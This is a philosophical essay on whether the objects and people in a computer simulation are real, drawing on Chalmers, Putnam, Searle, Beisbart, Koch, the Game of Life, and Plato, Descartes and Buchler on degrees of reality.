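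In *Reason, Truth, and History* (1981), Putnam applied this to a brain that has always been in a vat. Its word "tree" has never been linked to trees, but it has a close causal connection with the electronic impulses, or program features, that produce its tree experiences. Putnam thought the word might refer to these. If so, the brain is "right, not wrong" to think there is a tree in front of it.

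Putnam is better known for drawing a different conclusion, that nobody could truly think "I am a brain in a vat". If a brain in a vat used the word "brain", it would refer to something in the simulation, and the brain in the vat is not in the simulation. Chalmers considers this a distraction, because people can describe their situation in words whose meanings don't depend on their surroundings in this way. For example, Ruth could truly think "I am in a computer simulation".

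Chalmers makes the same argument about Neo, who is bald in his pod. When Neo thinks "I have hair", he is right, because his word "hair" refers to virtual hair, which he has. Likewise, people whose brains are in New York can be right to think they are in Tucson, if their word "Tucson" has only ever referred to the virtual city.

But suppose someone hooked you up to a simulation yesterday and showed you a casino in Las Vegas. You would be wrong to think you were in Las Vegas, because you learned the name from the physical city. By contrast, people created this morning inside a new simulation, with ready-made memories, would be right about their present surroundings and wrong about the past. So if the engineer did load Ruth's memories this morning, she may be right that there is a lemon tree in her yard and wrong that she watered it yesterday.

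Chalmers welcomes this account of reference but doesn't rest his case on it, for two reasons. One is that a word can have regular causes and still refer to nothing. Chemists once used "phlogiston" for a substance that burning things were supposed to give off. Real chemical processes led them to use the word, but there was no phlogiston. A sceptic can say that Ruth's word "tree" also has regular causes but refers to nothing.

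The other reason is that the meaning of many words doesn't depend on the speaker's surroundings. "Three", "object", "person", "cause" and "philosopher" seem to mean the same on any planet. If Ruth says "I'm talking to three philosophers", she is right only if there are three philosophers there, and we can't make her right by taking "philosopher" to refer to three bits of software.

In 2003, Chalmers treated "friend" and "action" in the same way. He thought that people in a simulation really act and really have friends, provided that the friends have minds. The rest of Ruth's town can't guarantee that they do. In *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat* (2023), Helton argues that scepticism about the external world may be two problems, one for knowledge that depends on other minds and one for knowledge that doesn't, and that they may need different solutions.

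### The argument from structure

So Chalmers needs a reason to think that "tree" isn't like "phlogiston" when Ruth uses it. His reason is structuralism, the view that physical theories describe only how things are related and what they do. He compares Nonsim Universe, which is our universe without any simulator, with Sim Universe, which is a simulation of it. Our physical theories are true if we are in Nonsim Universe. Chalmers argues that they are also true if we are in Sim Universe, because they describe only structure and the two universes have the same structure.

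To show what it means for a theory to be structural, Chalmers uses a method developed by Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis. Write down a complete physical theory T, using words such as "mass", "charge", "space" and "time". Then take the words out and say only that there are *some* properties related as the theory requires:

$$T(\text{mass},\text{charge},\text{space},\text{time})\;\longrightarrow\;\exists\varphi\,\exists\psi\,\exists\mu\,\exists\nu\;T(\varphi,\psi,\mu,\nu)$$

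The symbol ∃ means "there is". Structuralists hold that the sentence on the right has the same content as the theory on the left. The sentence replaces all the theory's terms at once, so it picks out photons, distances and masses together, by how they relate to one another. This answers the worry about simulated photons that don't travel anywhere.

Ordinary statements get the same treatment. "There is an object with a mass of two kilograms three metres from me" becomes

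$$\exists x\,\exists\varphi\,\exists\psi\;\big(R_1(\varphi)\wedge R_2(\psi)\wedge\varphi(x)=2\wedge\psi(x,\text{me})=3\big)$$

where R<sub>1</sub> is the role of mass in kilograms and R<sub>2</sub> is the role of distance in metres. In Ruth's universe, φ might read a number from one part of a data structure, and ψ might work out a number from the recorded positions of two of them. If φ and ψ are related to each other and to Ruth's experience as the roles require, the statement is true when she makes it.

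The mathematician Max Newman noticed a problem with this in 1928. If the sentences contain only logic and mathematics, any large enough collection of objects makes them true, because you can always define relations among the objects that fit the pattern. A large enough heap of sand would satisfy the whole of physics. To rule this out, Chalmers requires that the properties be reasonably natural and that causes or laws of nature connect them, with further connections to experience. The computer must then really have the right causal structure, and people who think simulated objects are fictions will deny that it does.

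Another doubt is whether structure is all there is to physical things. A 2022 review of Chalmers's *Reality+* in the journal *Philosophy* suggests that some of what makes something a real quark may be hidden from human intelligence, and challenges the assumption that reality contains only what scientists can discover. Chalmers can grant much of this. His structuralism is a view about what physical claims mean, and he allows that the property playing the mass role may have a hidden nature. But he denies that things must have one particular hidden nature for our theories to be true. If the engineer's quarks have some further nature that Ruth's lack, then Ruth's aren't quarks in the engineer's sense, but her theory can still be true because it was never about the engineer's quarks.

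Someone might also ask why structure should be enough for a tree if, as Chalmers believes, it isn't enough for a mind. As a dualist, he holds that consciousness is something over and above the physical. Stoljar, in *Chalmers v Chalmers*, argues that this dualism is inconsistent with Chalmers's structuralism. Chalmers, in *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, replies that the two views, as people usually understand them, aren't even apparently in tension. He distinguishes physical things, which we know by what they do, from a toothache, which we know by having it. That is at least a principled place to draw the line, though anyone who thinks we also have some direct knowledge of physical things will want to draw it elsewhere.

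The reviewer in *Philosophy* has another objection, less to do with physics. The reviewer invents a word, "tabby", for anything that plays the causal role of a table. A sceptic who denies knowing that there are tables can agree that there are tabbies. The sceptic won't say that there is a table in the kitchen, since the thing there may be simulated. Chalmers will say that there is one, but he can't tell whether it is simulated either. They have ruled out exactly the same possibilities, and differ only over when to use the word "table".

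This seems largely right as an objection to Chalmers's answer to scepticism, and Chalmers himself says that his analysis doesn't prove we know a great deal about the external world. It is a weaker objection to what he says about Ruth, since the question there is whether she is right about her tree, not how much she knows. It does show that the answer depends on whether her word "tree" works like "tabby". The best evidence that it does is that people went on calling objects solid after learning that they are mostly empty space.

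The claim that there are tabbies is not trivially true either. Chalmers describes a case in which someone's experiences have no cause and form an orderly life by coincidence. That person's beliefs about trees would be false, because there would be nothing for them to be about.

### Space

The philosopher Terry Horgan rejects simulation realism because, as Chalmers describes his view, experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, which we attribute to the things around us. Ruth's experience is exactly like that of a woman looking at an ordinary tree, so she too takes the trunk to be below the branches and a few metres away. But nothing in the computer is arranged that way. The record of the trunk might be anywhere in memory, and the record of a lemon might be on another chip. So on this view Ruth is wrong about where things are, and therefore about nearly everything.

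Chalmers replies that what we perceive has two levels. An apple looks as if a simple, uniform redness were spread over its surface. He calls this quality Edenic, because in a Garden of Eden things would be exactly as they look. We have no scientific reason to think that apples have it. Their surfaces reflect some wavelengths more than others, which is nothing like the redness we seem to see. We are still right to call apples red, because in ordinary use "red" applies to whatever normally causes our red experiences.

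Chalmers thinks the same has happened to space. Edenic space is Euclidean, the same for every observer, and the basic container of everything. In modern physics, space is curved, lengths depend on the observer's motion, and on some theories space arises from something that isn't spatial. Yet Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. Our Edenic beliefs are false whether or not we are in a simulation, and our ordinary beliefs can be true either way.

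Horgan accepts a very similar account of colour but resists it for space, because he thinks the space we live in *is* Edenic and that science has done nothing to undermine this. He also says that even if science had undermined it, digital relations couldn't count as spatial ones. Chalmers finds the grounds for this restriction unclear. He adds that the restriction is a piece of theory and doesn't inherit the support of the original intuition, which he has already accommodated.

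The reply is good, but a defender of Horgan could say that the space physics describes differs only slightly from Eden. Relativistic distances are so close to the ones we seem to see that rulers work perfectly well, whereas two numbers in a computer's memory are nothing like a trunk below a branch. Chalmers concedes that our experience may not be fully committed to space being Euclidean or fundamental, and he relies most on relativity, where the difference from everyday space is hardest to notice.

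If space arises from something nonspatial, our case is much more like Ruth's. Chalmers thinks we don't need to wait for physicists to settle whether it does, because what matters is how we would react. If they announced tomorrow that space arises from something else, few people would conclude that nobody has ever been six feet tall. This seems right, and it is hard to see why learning that the something else is in a computer should change our minds.

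Christopher Peacocke, another philosopher, disputes the idea that we can describe the role of space without already mentioning space. Chalmers's description has three parts: things change location continuously as they move, things that are closer together affect each other more, and things at a certain distance tend to cause experiences of being at that distance. Peacocke argues that motion and interaction aren't enough to pick out space. He imagines a world with two spatial dimensions that contains sound events, each of which affects only others close to it in pitch. The sounds can move through the two dimensions, as a hurricane moves, and also up and down in pitch. Pitch is then involved in motion and interaction just as a third spatial dimension would be, but Peacocke says it still isn't a dimension of space. So the part about experience has to distinguish space from pitch. But spatial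 experiences are experiences *of space*, so the description is circular.

Chalmers answers the charge of circularity with the distinction he used against Horgan, between Edenic space and the space we actually live in. An experience is spatial because of its relation to Edenic space, so he is using one kind of space to identify the other. He thinks that even without Eden, we can recognise a spatial experience, whatever space turns out to be, and then ask what causes it. In a simulation, certain digital relations cause it.

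Chalmers also thinks that Peacocke's example more or less stipulates that pitch isn't spatial. He asks us to suppose instead that one of our own three dimensions turned out to have been pitch all along, and that differences in pitch had always caused our experiences of, say, height. He thinks we would say we had learned that pitch partly makes up space. This is persuasive, and it is the relevant version for a simulation, where digital relations do cause the inhabitants' experiences of height and distance. Chalmers admits that the case would be less clear if pitch affected motion and interaction but not experience.

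If experience has to be part of what picks out space, it is unclear whether a simulated universe with nobody in it contains any space, however accurately the computer tracks its galaxies. Chalmers is interested in finding a description of the space role that leaves experience out, partly because physicists would prefer one, but he doesn't claim to have it. For now, his argument that Ruth's yard is real still depends on Ruth's experience, as it did in 2003.

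### What the two universes don't share

The argument from structure also requires Sim Universe to have the same structure as Nonsim Universe, and strictly speaking it doesn't. Chalmers himself lists the differences. Simulated mass is less fundamental than unsimulated mass. The laws of a simulated universe can have exceptions, and a processor stands between each cause and its effect. There is a great deal of extra activity in the hardware, and a larger world outside the simulation. Somebody designed the simulation and could change it or shut it down at any time.

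Most of these are additions, which don't undermine the argument if it covers only positive claims, such as "There is a tree in my yard", and not claims like "There is nothing beyond the stars we can see." But Nonsim Universe might have fundamental properties and exceptionless laws that Sim Universe would lack. Chalmers responds by imagining an unsimulated universe that lacks them too. If we discovered that mass derives from something deeper, or that the law of gravitation holds only in our part of the cosmos, we wouldn't conclude that nothing has mass. So being fundamental isn't part of what we mean by "mass", and Ruth isn't wrong to say that her postbag is heavy just because its mass isn't fundamental.

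This is convincing, but it limits what the argument can establish. Chalmers can count Ruth's ordinary beliefs as true only because they don't include the belief that her world is fundamental. If a physicist in her town said that electrons are the bottom level of reality, the claim would be false, even if a physicist in the engineer's town could truthfully say the same thing. The it-from-bit argument has the same limit, since it starts from the premises that Ruth's world is made of bits and that somebody created it.

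Chalmers can claim only that virtual objects exist as much as ordinary ones do. He wrote in 2003 that "in the deep respects, virtual objects are no less real than ordinary objects". His reason was that anyone who refuses to count a virtual table as an object, because no exact set of bits is the table, should refuse to count an ordinary table for the same reason. That works against someone who thinks there is nothing in the computer for Ruth to see, but not against someone who agrees that the lemon tree is there and matches her description, and who ranks it below the engineer's trees because it couldn't exist without the engineer's computer.

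## Does a computer contain the world it simulates, or only describe it?

When a thunderstorm passes over Ruth's town, the program raises the moisture value of each patch of soil and the letters in Ruth's bag go soft, but the engineer's office stays dry. John Searle used this contrast in 1980 to argue against the idea that a computer could understand anything by running the right program. He said that nobody expects a computer model of a rainstorm to leave people drenched, and asked why anyone would expect a model of understanding to understand. In *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, Reichert cites a recent use of the comparison by Anil Seth. Reichert grants that it usefully reminds people that a simulation is not the thing simulated, but denies that it proves anything about computers by itself.

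The usual reply to Searle is that a simulated storm would wet the people inside the simulation, not those outside it. In Hofstadter's *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), three students argue about a simulated hurricane. Chris points out that the floor of the machine room doesn't flood. Sandy answers that a detailed enough program could include simulated people who would feel the wind and rain as we do. Sandy adds that anyone who looks for broken wires in the computer is confusing levels. The damage consists of broken links and altered values in the machine's memory, and you need "computational glasses" to see it. Chris objects that nobody has ever associated that kind of devastation with hurricanes, and that with suitable glasses you could call anything a hurricane. Sandy accepts this, because we recognise hurricanes by their effects and they have no hidden essence.

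The reply does show that the dry floor isn't evidence against a storm in the engineer's computer. A storm wets only the things it acts on, and this one would act on Ruth's town, so the office carpet would be dry whether or not the storm existed. But the reply also assumes that the computer contains people for the rain to fall on. A novelist can write that the rain soaked everyone in the village, and it will be true in the novel that they got wet, even though the book contains no people.

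Sandy has a better point about arithmetic. If a simulation is never the real thing, then a computer that simulates adding up a bill only appears to add, which is absurd, since it gets the total. So simulating some things does produce the real thing, and we need to know whether storms and postwomen are among them. A third student, Pat, thinks they aren't. When a radio operator decodes Morse code, the decoding reveals a person at the other end. Pat calls the simulated storm a shadow with nothing to cast it, because decoding the computer's memory reveals no storm behind the numbers.

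### Galaxies in a computer

Philosophers who agree with Pat are usually fictionalists, who hold that simulated objects exist only according to a story that the computer supports. *Virtual Realism* (Beisbart 2019) starts with a ten-year-old, Tina, who asks for a cat for Christmas and gets a headset. When she wears it, she sees a cat walking around a dining room, and it purrs when she presses a switch. On Chalmers's view, her parents have given her a virtual cat, a digital object that really exists. Tina tells her father, who helps scientists run simulations, that in that case he must deal with real virtual galaxies every day.

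Beisbart thinks she is right about what follows. A simulation of the early universe begins with particles of dark matter spread almost evenly through space. Gravity amplifies tiny irregularities and pulls the particles into clumps, which cosmologists interpret as galaxies. Unlike users of virtual reality, cosmologists don't look at these objects through a headset or interfere once the program is running, but Beisbart argues that neither difference matters. Astronomers also look at actual galaxies as pictures on a screen, and it would be strange for a realist to believe in an object that existed only while somebody looked at it through a headset. So if Tina's cat exists, the simulated galaxies do too, along with the massless levers and sizeless particles of many other simulations.

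Beisbart finds that far too much to believe in, and unnecessary. Scientists often study an imagined system in place of an actual one, such as a set of points that have mass but no size. The imagined system is their model, and the equations describe it. On his account, a simulation adds more description, with far more detail and better pictures, so the cosmologists' computer no more contains galaxies than the equations on their whiteboard do.

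Beisbart also argues that the fictionalist has the simpler theory, because realists add virtual cats to a world that already contains the hardware. This argument is less convincing, because Chalmers takes the cat to consist of processes in the hardware, which everybody already accepts. Recognising the cat needn't add anything to the world, just as recognising a wave adds nothing to the water.

It is harder to say which processes are the cat. A general-purpose computer has a few processors that switch between everything the program tracks, and none is reserved for the cat. A data structure, in the programmer's sense, is a way of organising information, which is too abstract to cause anything. The cat corresponds to some very complicated aspect of the machine's changing state, and Beisbart says that identifying an object with an aspect of a process "sounds like a category mistake".

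"Description" is an awkward word for Ruth's town, though. Vidal (2008), in *The Future of Scientific Simulations*, distinguishes programs that model the world we know from programs that model worlds as they could be. A tide forecast describes an actual bay and can be wrong about it. Ruth's town isn't modeled on a real place, so if the processor rounds a number and a lemon falls slightly early, there is no correct time to compare it with. Beisbart would answer that the program describes an imagined town. There would be several such towns: one that fits the original equations, one in which time moves in small jumps, and one that includes the rounding errors. A realist has to choose which one to call real, but the choice isn't arbitrary, since only the last matches what the machine does.

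Fictionalism also has a consequence for Ruth that it doesn't have for Tina's cat. Beisbart borrows an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which children playing in a wood agree that tree stumps are bears. If there are thirty stumps, there are thirty bears in the game, but only the stumps exist. The bears can be hungry only in the game. If Ruth is a character in this sense, her toothache hurts only in the story. So anyone who thinks she is conscious has to reject fictionalism about her, but can still be a fictionalist about her lemon tree.

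### The virtual Coke

In Koch's example, two friends who dress up as Gandalf and Frodo pass four of Chalmers's five tests of reality but are still acting out a fiction. Chalmers's reply to examples like this is that video games involve fictions because people play roles in them, but virtual worlds in general need not. He sees no fiction when two people meet as avatars in the online world Second Life, talk about the weather and philosophy, and go to a concert.

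Koch answers that Chalmers has chosen a scene made up mostly of talk, which is real wherever it happens. Koch puts the avatars in a café near the beach, where a waiter brings them coffee. The two people really met and talked, but it is a fiction that they sat in a café near a beach and that anyone served them coffee.

His theory of what people mean when they talk about such things is called object-fictionalism. When a bystander watching the friends shouts, "Gandalf just saved Frodo's life!", she is saying that they have just behaved in a way that counts, according to *The Lord of the Rings*, as Gandalf saving Frodo. She isn't pretending to say something or reporting a passage in the novel, and she would be wrong if the friends had behaved differently. In the same way, "There's a Coke on the counter" can be true of a virtual shop because of what the computer is doing, but only given a fiction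 according to which that activity counts as a Coke being on the counter.

This also gives Koch an answer to one of Chalmers's main arguments. Chalmers argues that virtual objects are digital objects because they have certain causal powers that only digital objects have. You could argue equally well that Gandalf and Frodo are the two friends, because Gandalf and Frodo can affect each other and only the two friends have that power.

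The parody works against a virtual Coke, which can't refresh anyone, but it works less well against a detailed simulation. Koch notes that the friend has only an ordinary person's powers, so the book has to supply Gandalf's. In the simulation, when a lemon drops from Ruth's tree, the program calculates the dent in the soil and the bird's startled reaction from the states of the lemon, the soil and the bird. Nobody has to look up what happens next in a story.

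Koch doesn't apply his theory to that kind of case, since he accepts Chalmers's view of permanent simulations. He can consistently do this because his argument depends on virtual objects failing the fifth test. We need a fiction to connect the code with a Coke because the code isn't genuinely a Coke. For people who had always lived in the simulation, the code would genuinely be a Coke, so they would need no fiction.

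He probably can't stop there. Suppose the engineer puts on a headset and walks into Ruth's kitchen, where they both look at a lemon on the table. The same process in the computer is responsible for what they both see, yet by Koch's standard Ruth is looking at a real lemon and the engineer is taking part in a fiction. Both can be true if they differ only in their words, so that the thing on the table counts as a lemon in Ruth's language but not in the engineer's. But then there *is* a thing on the table, and the fictionalist has given up the idea that the computer only describes one. Koch seems content with this, since he agrees that the digital object exists. Someone who thinks, with Beisbart, that no such object exists should not concede that Ruth's lemon is real, because running the machine for longer, or having people live in it, doesn't make it any easier to divide into cats and lemons.

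The concession also doesn't settle what the engineer should say about Ruth. "Lemon" can refer to different things in the two languages, but "person" can't, as Chalmers himself holds. So Ruth can't be both a person to her neighbours and a character to the engineer.

### How to run any program on a stone

Searle came to deny something both sides have assumed so far, that it is a plain fact which processes are going on in the computer. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he points out that a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody says you could make one out of pigeons. People in the field do say you could make a computer out of pigeons, because a computer is anything whose states you can treat as 0s and 1s. Searle concludes that you can treat anything this way. He says the wall behind him is running Wordstar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of moving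 molecules in it has the same structure as the program.

Hilary Putnam turned the idea into a theorem, in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. It concerns finite automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule saying which state follows which. Take an automaton with two states, A and B, that simply alternates between them. Now pick up a stone from the engineer's driveway and watch it from 12:00 to 12:07. Light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so Putnam argues that it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Call the range of states it passes through in the first minute s<sub>1</sub>, in the second minute s<sub>2</sub>, and so on up to s<sub>7</sub>. Then define two new states of the stone:

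$$a = s_1 \lor s_3 \lor s_5 \lor s_7 \qquad\qquad b = s_2 \lor s_4 \lor s_6$$

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the stone is in state *a* whenever it is in any of the four odd-numbered ranges. Finally, let *a* stand for A and *b* for B.

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the stone's states | s<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>2</sub> | s<sub>3</sub> | s<sub>4</sub> | s<sub>5</sub> | s<sub>6</sub> | s<sub>7</sub> |
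| New name | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The stone has gone through the right states in the right order, so by this standard it has run the program. The same method works for a bigger automaton. We can list the states that Ruth's town goes through in a morning, divide the stone's morning into the same number of pieces, and pair each piece with a state, so by this standard the stone has simulated Ruth.

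You could conclude that Ruth is living in every stone, which is close to the novelist Greg Egan's "dust theory". Searle concludes instead that something runs a program only if somebody interprets it that way. If he is right, the engineer's computer contains changing voltages, and the storm, the tree and the postwoman are the engineer's interpretation of them.

### What the stone lacks

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, makes two objections to the claim that the stone runs the program. The first is that the stone got from *a* to *b* by luck. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the stone would have gone into some state that isn't on the list. A machine that runs the program has to go from A to B however it came to be in A. The second is that a program also covers things that don't happen. If a dog had run at Ruth this morning, she would have dropped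 her letters, and the computer would have calculated that. Putnam's mapping includes no state of the stone that corresponds to this, because it reproduces only one run of the program, as a videotape of Ruth's morning would.

Chalmers then shows that these two requirements are easier to meet than they look. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a long series of states, and a dial, a part that stays in whichever of many positions you put it. With the dial at 1, we pair the clock's states with the run that actually happens. With the dial at 2, we pair them with a run that starts from one of the automaton's unused states, and we continue until every state has a partner. All the "would have" statements are then true. Most ordinary objects probably contain something that can serve as a clock, and a mark on a rock can serve as a dial.

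Chalmers blames this on the kind of automaton that Putnam used. Its states have no parts, and because it takes no input, it can only follow one fixed sequence of states. Allowing input helps, but an object that has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs will still implement any automaton with input and partless states that gives the same outputs. For example, a machine that prints 0 whatever you type, if it has a dial and keeps a record, also implements a program that checks whether your number is prime and then prints 0 regardless of the result.

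Chalmers's solution is to specify the automaton component by component, as he does a brain's functional organisation. He calls the result a combinatorial state automaton. An object implements it only if it has a separate physical region for every component, and only if these regions would follow the automaton's rules in affecting one another for *every* combination of values, including those that never occur. An object could still meet these conditions trivially if every region recorded the previous contents of all the regions, because you could then label the results however you like. But with three components the records would triple in length at each step, and after a hundred steps they would be 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, times their original length, which is too long for any stone to hold.

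This seems to be a good answer to Putnam, though Chalmers acknowledges problems with it. An impossibly large cheating object would still pass. He thinks it shouldn't, but leaves the fix for later. The demand for separate regions may also be too strict, because ordinary computers move data around in memory and use pointers to keep track of it. The data for Ruth's lemon tree, for example, is unlikely to stay in one place on the chips. Chalmers suggests treating such a computer as implementing a more complicated automaton that has the right mathematical relation to the simple one.

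In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir accepts that stones don't run complex programs but argues that one machine can still run too many. Consider an electronic gate with two inputs and three voltage levels. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If only high counts as 1, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the gate is an AND-gate. If middle also counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR-gate. Both descriptions meet Chalmers's conditions without grouping unrelated states together. You could build a computer from such gates that runs Ruth's program on one reading and a different, equally complex program on the other. If running the right program is enough for a mind, that computer might have two minds, and Shagrir takes this as a reason to doubt that running the right program is enough.

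Chalmers had already accepted that one piece of matter could support more than one mind, as a powerful computer might if it ran two AI programs at once. Shagrir's case is stranger because the same voltages produce both patterns. Still, it doesn't bring back Searle's conclusion, since the gates have both patterns whichever one the engineer has in mind, and the stone has neither.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) gives up Putnam's full theorem and argues only that, over a limited time, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton executing a program. This avoids Chalmers's objections if that sequence is all that matters, and there is some reason to think it might be. Suppose the engineer disconnects every circuit that Ruth's program happens not to use this morning. Everything in the machine happens exactly as it would have otherwise, yet the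 computer no longer meets Chalmers's conditions, because it would now respond wrongly if a dog appeared. It is hard to believe that cutting an idle wire could stop a toothache. Chalmers mentions a similar argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin and says that it needs a longer treatment.

That is a serious problem for the view that Ruth's experience depends on the program. It is less of a problem for the claim that there is a storm, because being a storm depends partly on what would have happened in other conditions, such as whether the wind would have blown down a weaker fence.

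Searle expected people to tighten the definition of computation, and he allowed that a stricter one might exclude the wall. He thought this wouldn't answer his deeper objection, that a physical state is a computational state only if somebody assigns it that role. But Chalmers's conditions don't require anyone to assign roles. Once you have specified an automaton, whether a machine's parts would affect one another in that way is a fact about the machine. You choose which automaton to ask about, just as you choose whether to ask about an object's weight or its temperature, but the answer still depends on the machine.

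The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* illustrates the difference with a list of whole numbers. By Putnam's method, the list could "implement" any program if you paired 1 with the first step, 2 with the second, and so on. The numbers contribute nothing, because the pairing itself lists the steps. In the same way, to name the stone's states after moments in Ruth's morning, you would first have to know how her morning went. You could learn that from the engineer's computer but not from the stone.

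### The glider

So a computer really does run a particular program, or a few if Shagrir is right. But it doesn't follow that the objects we talk about are in the machine. This is easier to see with a much simpler world than Ruth's.

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. That is the whole physics. Now start with these five live cells, marked #, and apply the rules four times:

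```
start     step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

The original shape is back, one cell further down and one further to the right. If nothing gets in its way, it will go on like this for ever. Players call it a glider.

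The grid itself passes Chalmers's test easily if the program gives each cell its own place in memory. If you changed any cell from dead to live, its neighbours would respond according to the rules. You could even find the grid without being told about it, by changing one memory location at a time, letting the program take a step, and noting which other locations can be affected. Each location influences itself and eight others, so you can work out which cells are neighbours even if they are scattered across the chips. You couldn't tell whether to call a high voltage "live" or "dead", but the arrangement doesn't depend on that choice. This looks very much like discovering computational states in the physics, which Searle says nobody does.

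The glider is harder, because no part of the computer's memory is set aside for it. Of the five cells it occupies after four steps, only one was among the original five, and nothing physical has moved diagonally across the chip. This is the clearest case of the difficulty Beisbart raises about the cat. Beisbart notes that it also affects the simulated galaxies, since particles drift in and out of them and no single data structure corresponds to a galaxy.

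But the same reasoning would also make waves exist only in our description, since the water in a wave mostly goes up and down while the wave travels to the shore. Few people think that waves exist only because we talk about them. The glider behaves like a thing in the ways that count. It keeps its shape, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, and is destroyed if it runs into a solid block of live cells. It would do all this even if nobody had noticed or named it. A glider is also unlike Koch's Gandalf because no book is needed to get from the cells to the glider. Anything that has the cells in that pattern, changing by those rules, has a glider.

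A programmer can save memory by storing only the live cells' coordinates, and then an empty cell has no region of the machine to itself. Strictly, this program fails Chalmers's test, although it produces the same gliders. It would be odd to say that the gliders had gone, so the test needs loosening in roughly the way he suggests. Beisbart raises a different worry, about programs that estimate an area by picking random points and counting how many fall inside it. You could describe this as someone throwing pebbles at the area, though people usually don't. If that description is enough to make virtual pebbles exist, we can create objects by telling stories about any calculation. If their existence depends on how the user thinks of the program, the user decides whether they exist, which seems just as bad. The glider suggests a third answer, that the points are there whatever anyone thinks, but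 the pebbles are only a story because nothing about the points makes them pebbles rather than darts.

The comparison between the glider and the rain also fails here. "Glider" is just the name of a pattern, so a glider made of counters on a kitchen table is as much a glider as one in a computer. Sandy's arithmetic is similar, because carrying out the steps is doing arithmetic. By probing the memory, the engineer could also find a large moving pattern in the simulated town that changes the values of whatever it passes over, including the letters in Ruth's bag. But calling that pattern rain requires the further claim that rain is whatever does what rain does, as Chalmers claimed about photons. Beisbart and Pat would reject that claim, and nothing the engineer could find in the machine would force them to accept it.

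## Can one thing be more real than another?

Suppose the engineer gives up the idea that Ruth is a character in a story. The engineer accepts that there is a postwoman in the computer, and even that she feels her toothache, but still says that she is less real than the people in the office. This makes sense only if reality comes in degrees, as weight does. Seven is larger than five but not more prime, because a number is either prime or not. If being real is like being prime, anyone who admits that Ruth is real can't consistently say she is less real than the engineer.

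Most analytic philosophers now think that being real, like being a prime number, does not come in degrees. For much of the history of philosophy, the view that some things are more real than others was at least as popular.

### Plato's beds and Descartes's substances

In Book X of the *Republic*, Plato describes three beds and ranks them from most to least real. The first is the Form of the bed, the perfect pattern that all beds share. The second is the bed a carpenter makes by copying the Form, and the third is a painting that copies only the way the carpenter's bed looks. In Book V, he says that the beautiful things around us are also ugly in some way, so they lie between being and not being, and that only the Form of beauty is beautiful without qualification.

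It is tempting to put Ruth's lemon tree with the painter's bed. But her tree isn't a copy of any particular tree, and a detailed simulation tracks its sap and roots as well as its look. The classicist Gregory Vlastos also argued, in 1965, that Plato didn't mean that some things exist more than others. We call gold "real" when it is genuine, and in the same way the carpenter's bed exists but is a less perfect example of what a bed is. On this reading, Plato's scale measures how well a thing exemplifies its kind. The engineer could use it to say that Ruth is a less genuine person, but not that she exists less. (The engineer, being a copy of a Form too, doesn't get full marks either.)

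In the Third Meditation, Descartes ranks things by how much reality they have. Substances have more than modes, and an infinite substance has more than a finite one. A substance is a thing that can exist without depending on anything except God, and a mode is a way that a substance is, such as a lump of wax being round. Descartes needs this ranking for his proof that God exists. He holds that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect, and that the cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as the thing the idea represents. He has an idea of an infinite substance but is himself finite, so he concludes that an infinite substance must have caused the idea.

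Thomas Hobbes objected to Descartes's ranking of things by how real they are. He asked whether reality comes in degrees, and whether one thing can be more of a thing than another. Descartes repeated the ranking and said it was self-evident.

Even if you accept the scale, it doesn't obviously put Ruth below the engineer. Making something doesn't place you above it, since children are finite substances just as their parents are. Ruth's place on the scale depends on whether she is a substance or a mode. If she is a pattern in the computer's activity, she looks like a mode of the computer, as a wave is a way that water moves. But then a materialist should say that the engineer's mind is a mode of a brain. Descartes avoided that conclusion by holding that whatever thinks is a substance, and by that rule, if Ruth thinks, she is a substance too. He would have denied that a machine could think, but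 that objection is about whether Ruth is conscious and gives no reason to think that a conscious Ruth would be less real.

### Witches and whales

Justus Buchler rejected every such scale. His *Metaphysics of Natural Complexes* (1966) opens with the claim that "Whatever is, in whatever way, is a natural complex." Ivakhiv and Brahinsky (2025), in *Ontology 101-B*, list people, bodies, words, relations, laws, possibilities, myths, illusions, dreams and contradictions among the things he includes. Every natural complex has traits, which are complexes themselves, so nothing is simple. Every complex also belongs to at least one wider complex, which Buchler calls an order. When a complex holds its place in an order, he says that it "prevails" there, a word he prefers to "exists".

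A thing can belong to many orders. *Buchler's Ordinal Metaphysics and Process Theology* (Hare and Ryder, 1980) gives the example of a clock, which is a timepiece, a piece of furniture and a wooden object. Buchler calls what the clock is in each order an "integrity", and all its integrities together its "contour". The clock is the same clock in every order because each integrity belongs to the same contour.

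Buchler's principle of ontological parity rules out ranking complexes by how real, natural, genuine or ultimate they are. He calls the opposite view ontological priority. Gelber and Wallace (1986), in *Justus Buchler*, explain that he denies degrees of reality but accepts many other kinds of degree. The house you see is as real as the same house on its plot of land, and a house being pulled down is as real as the house you remember whole. God, if there is one, may be supreme in many ways but is no more real than the half-demolished house. By the same reasoning, making Ruth's world doesn't make the engineer more real than she is.

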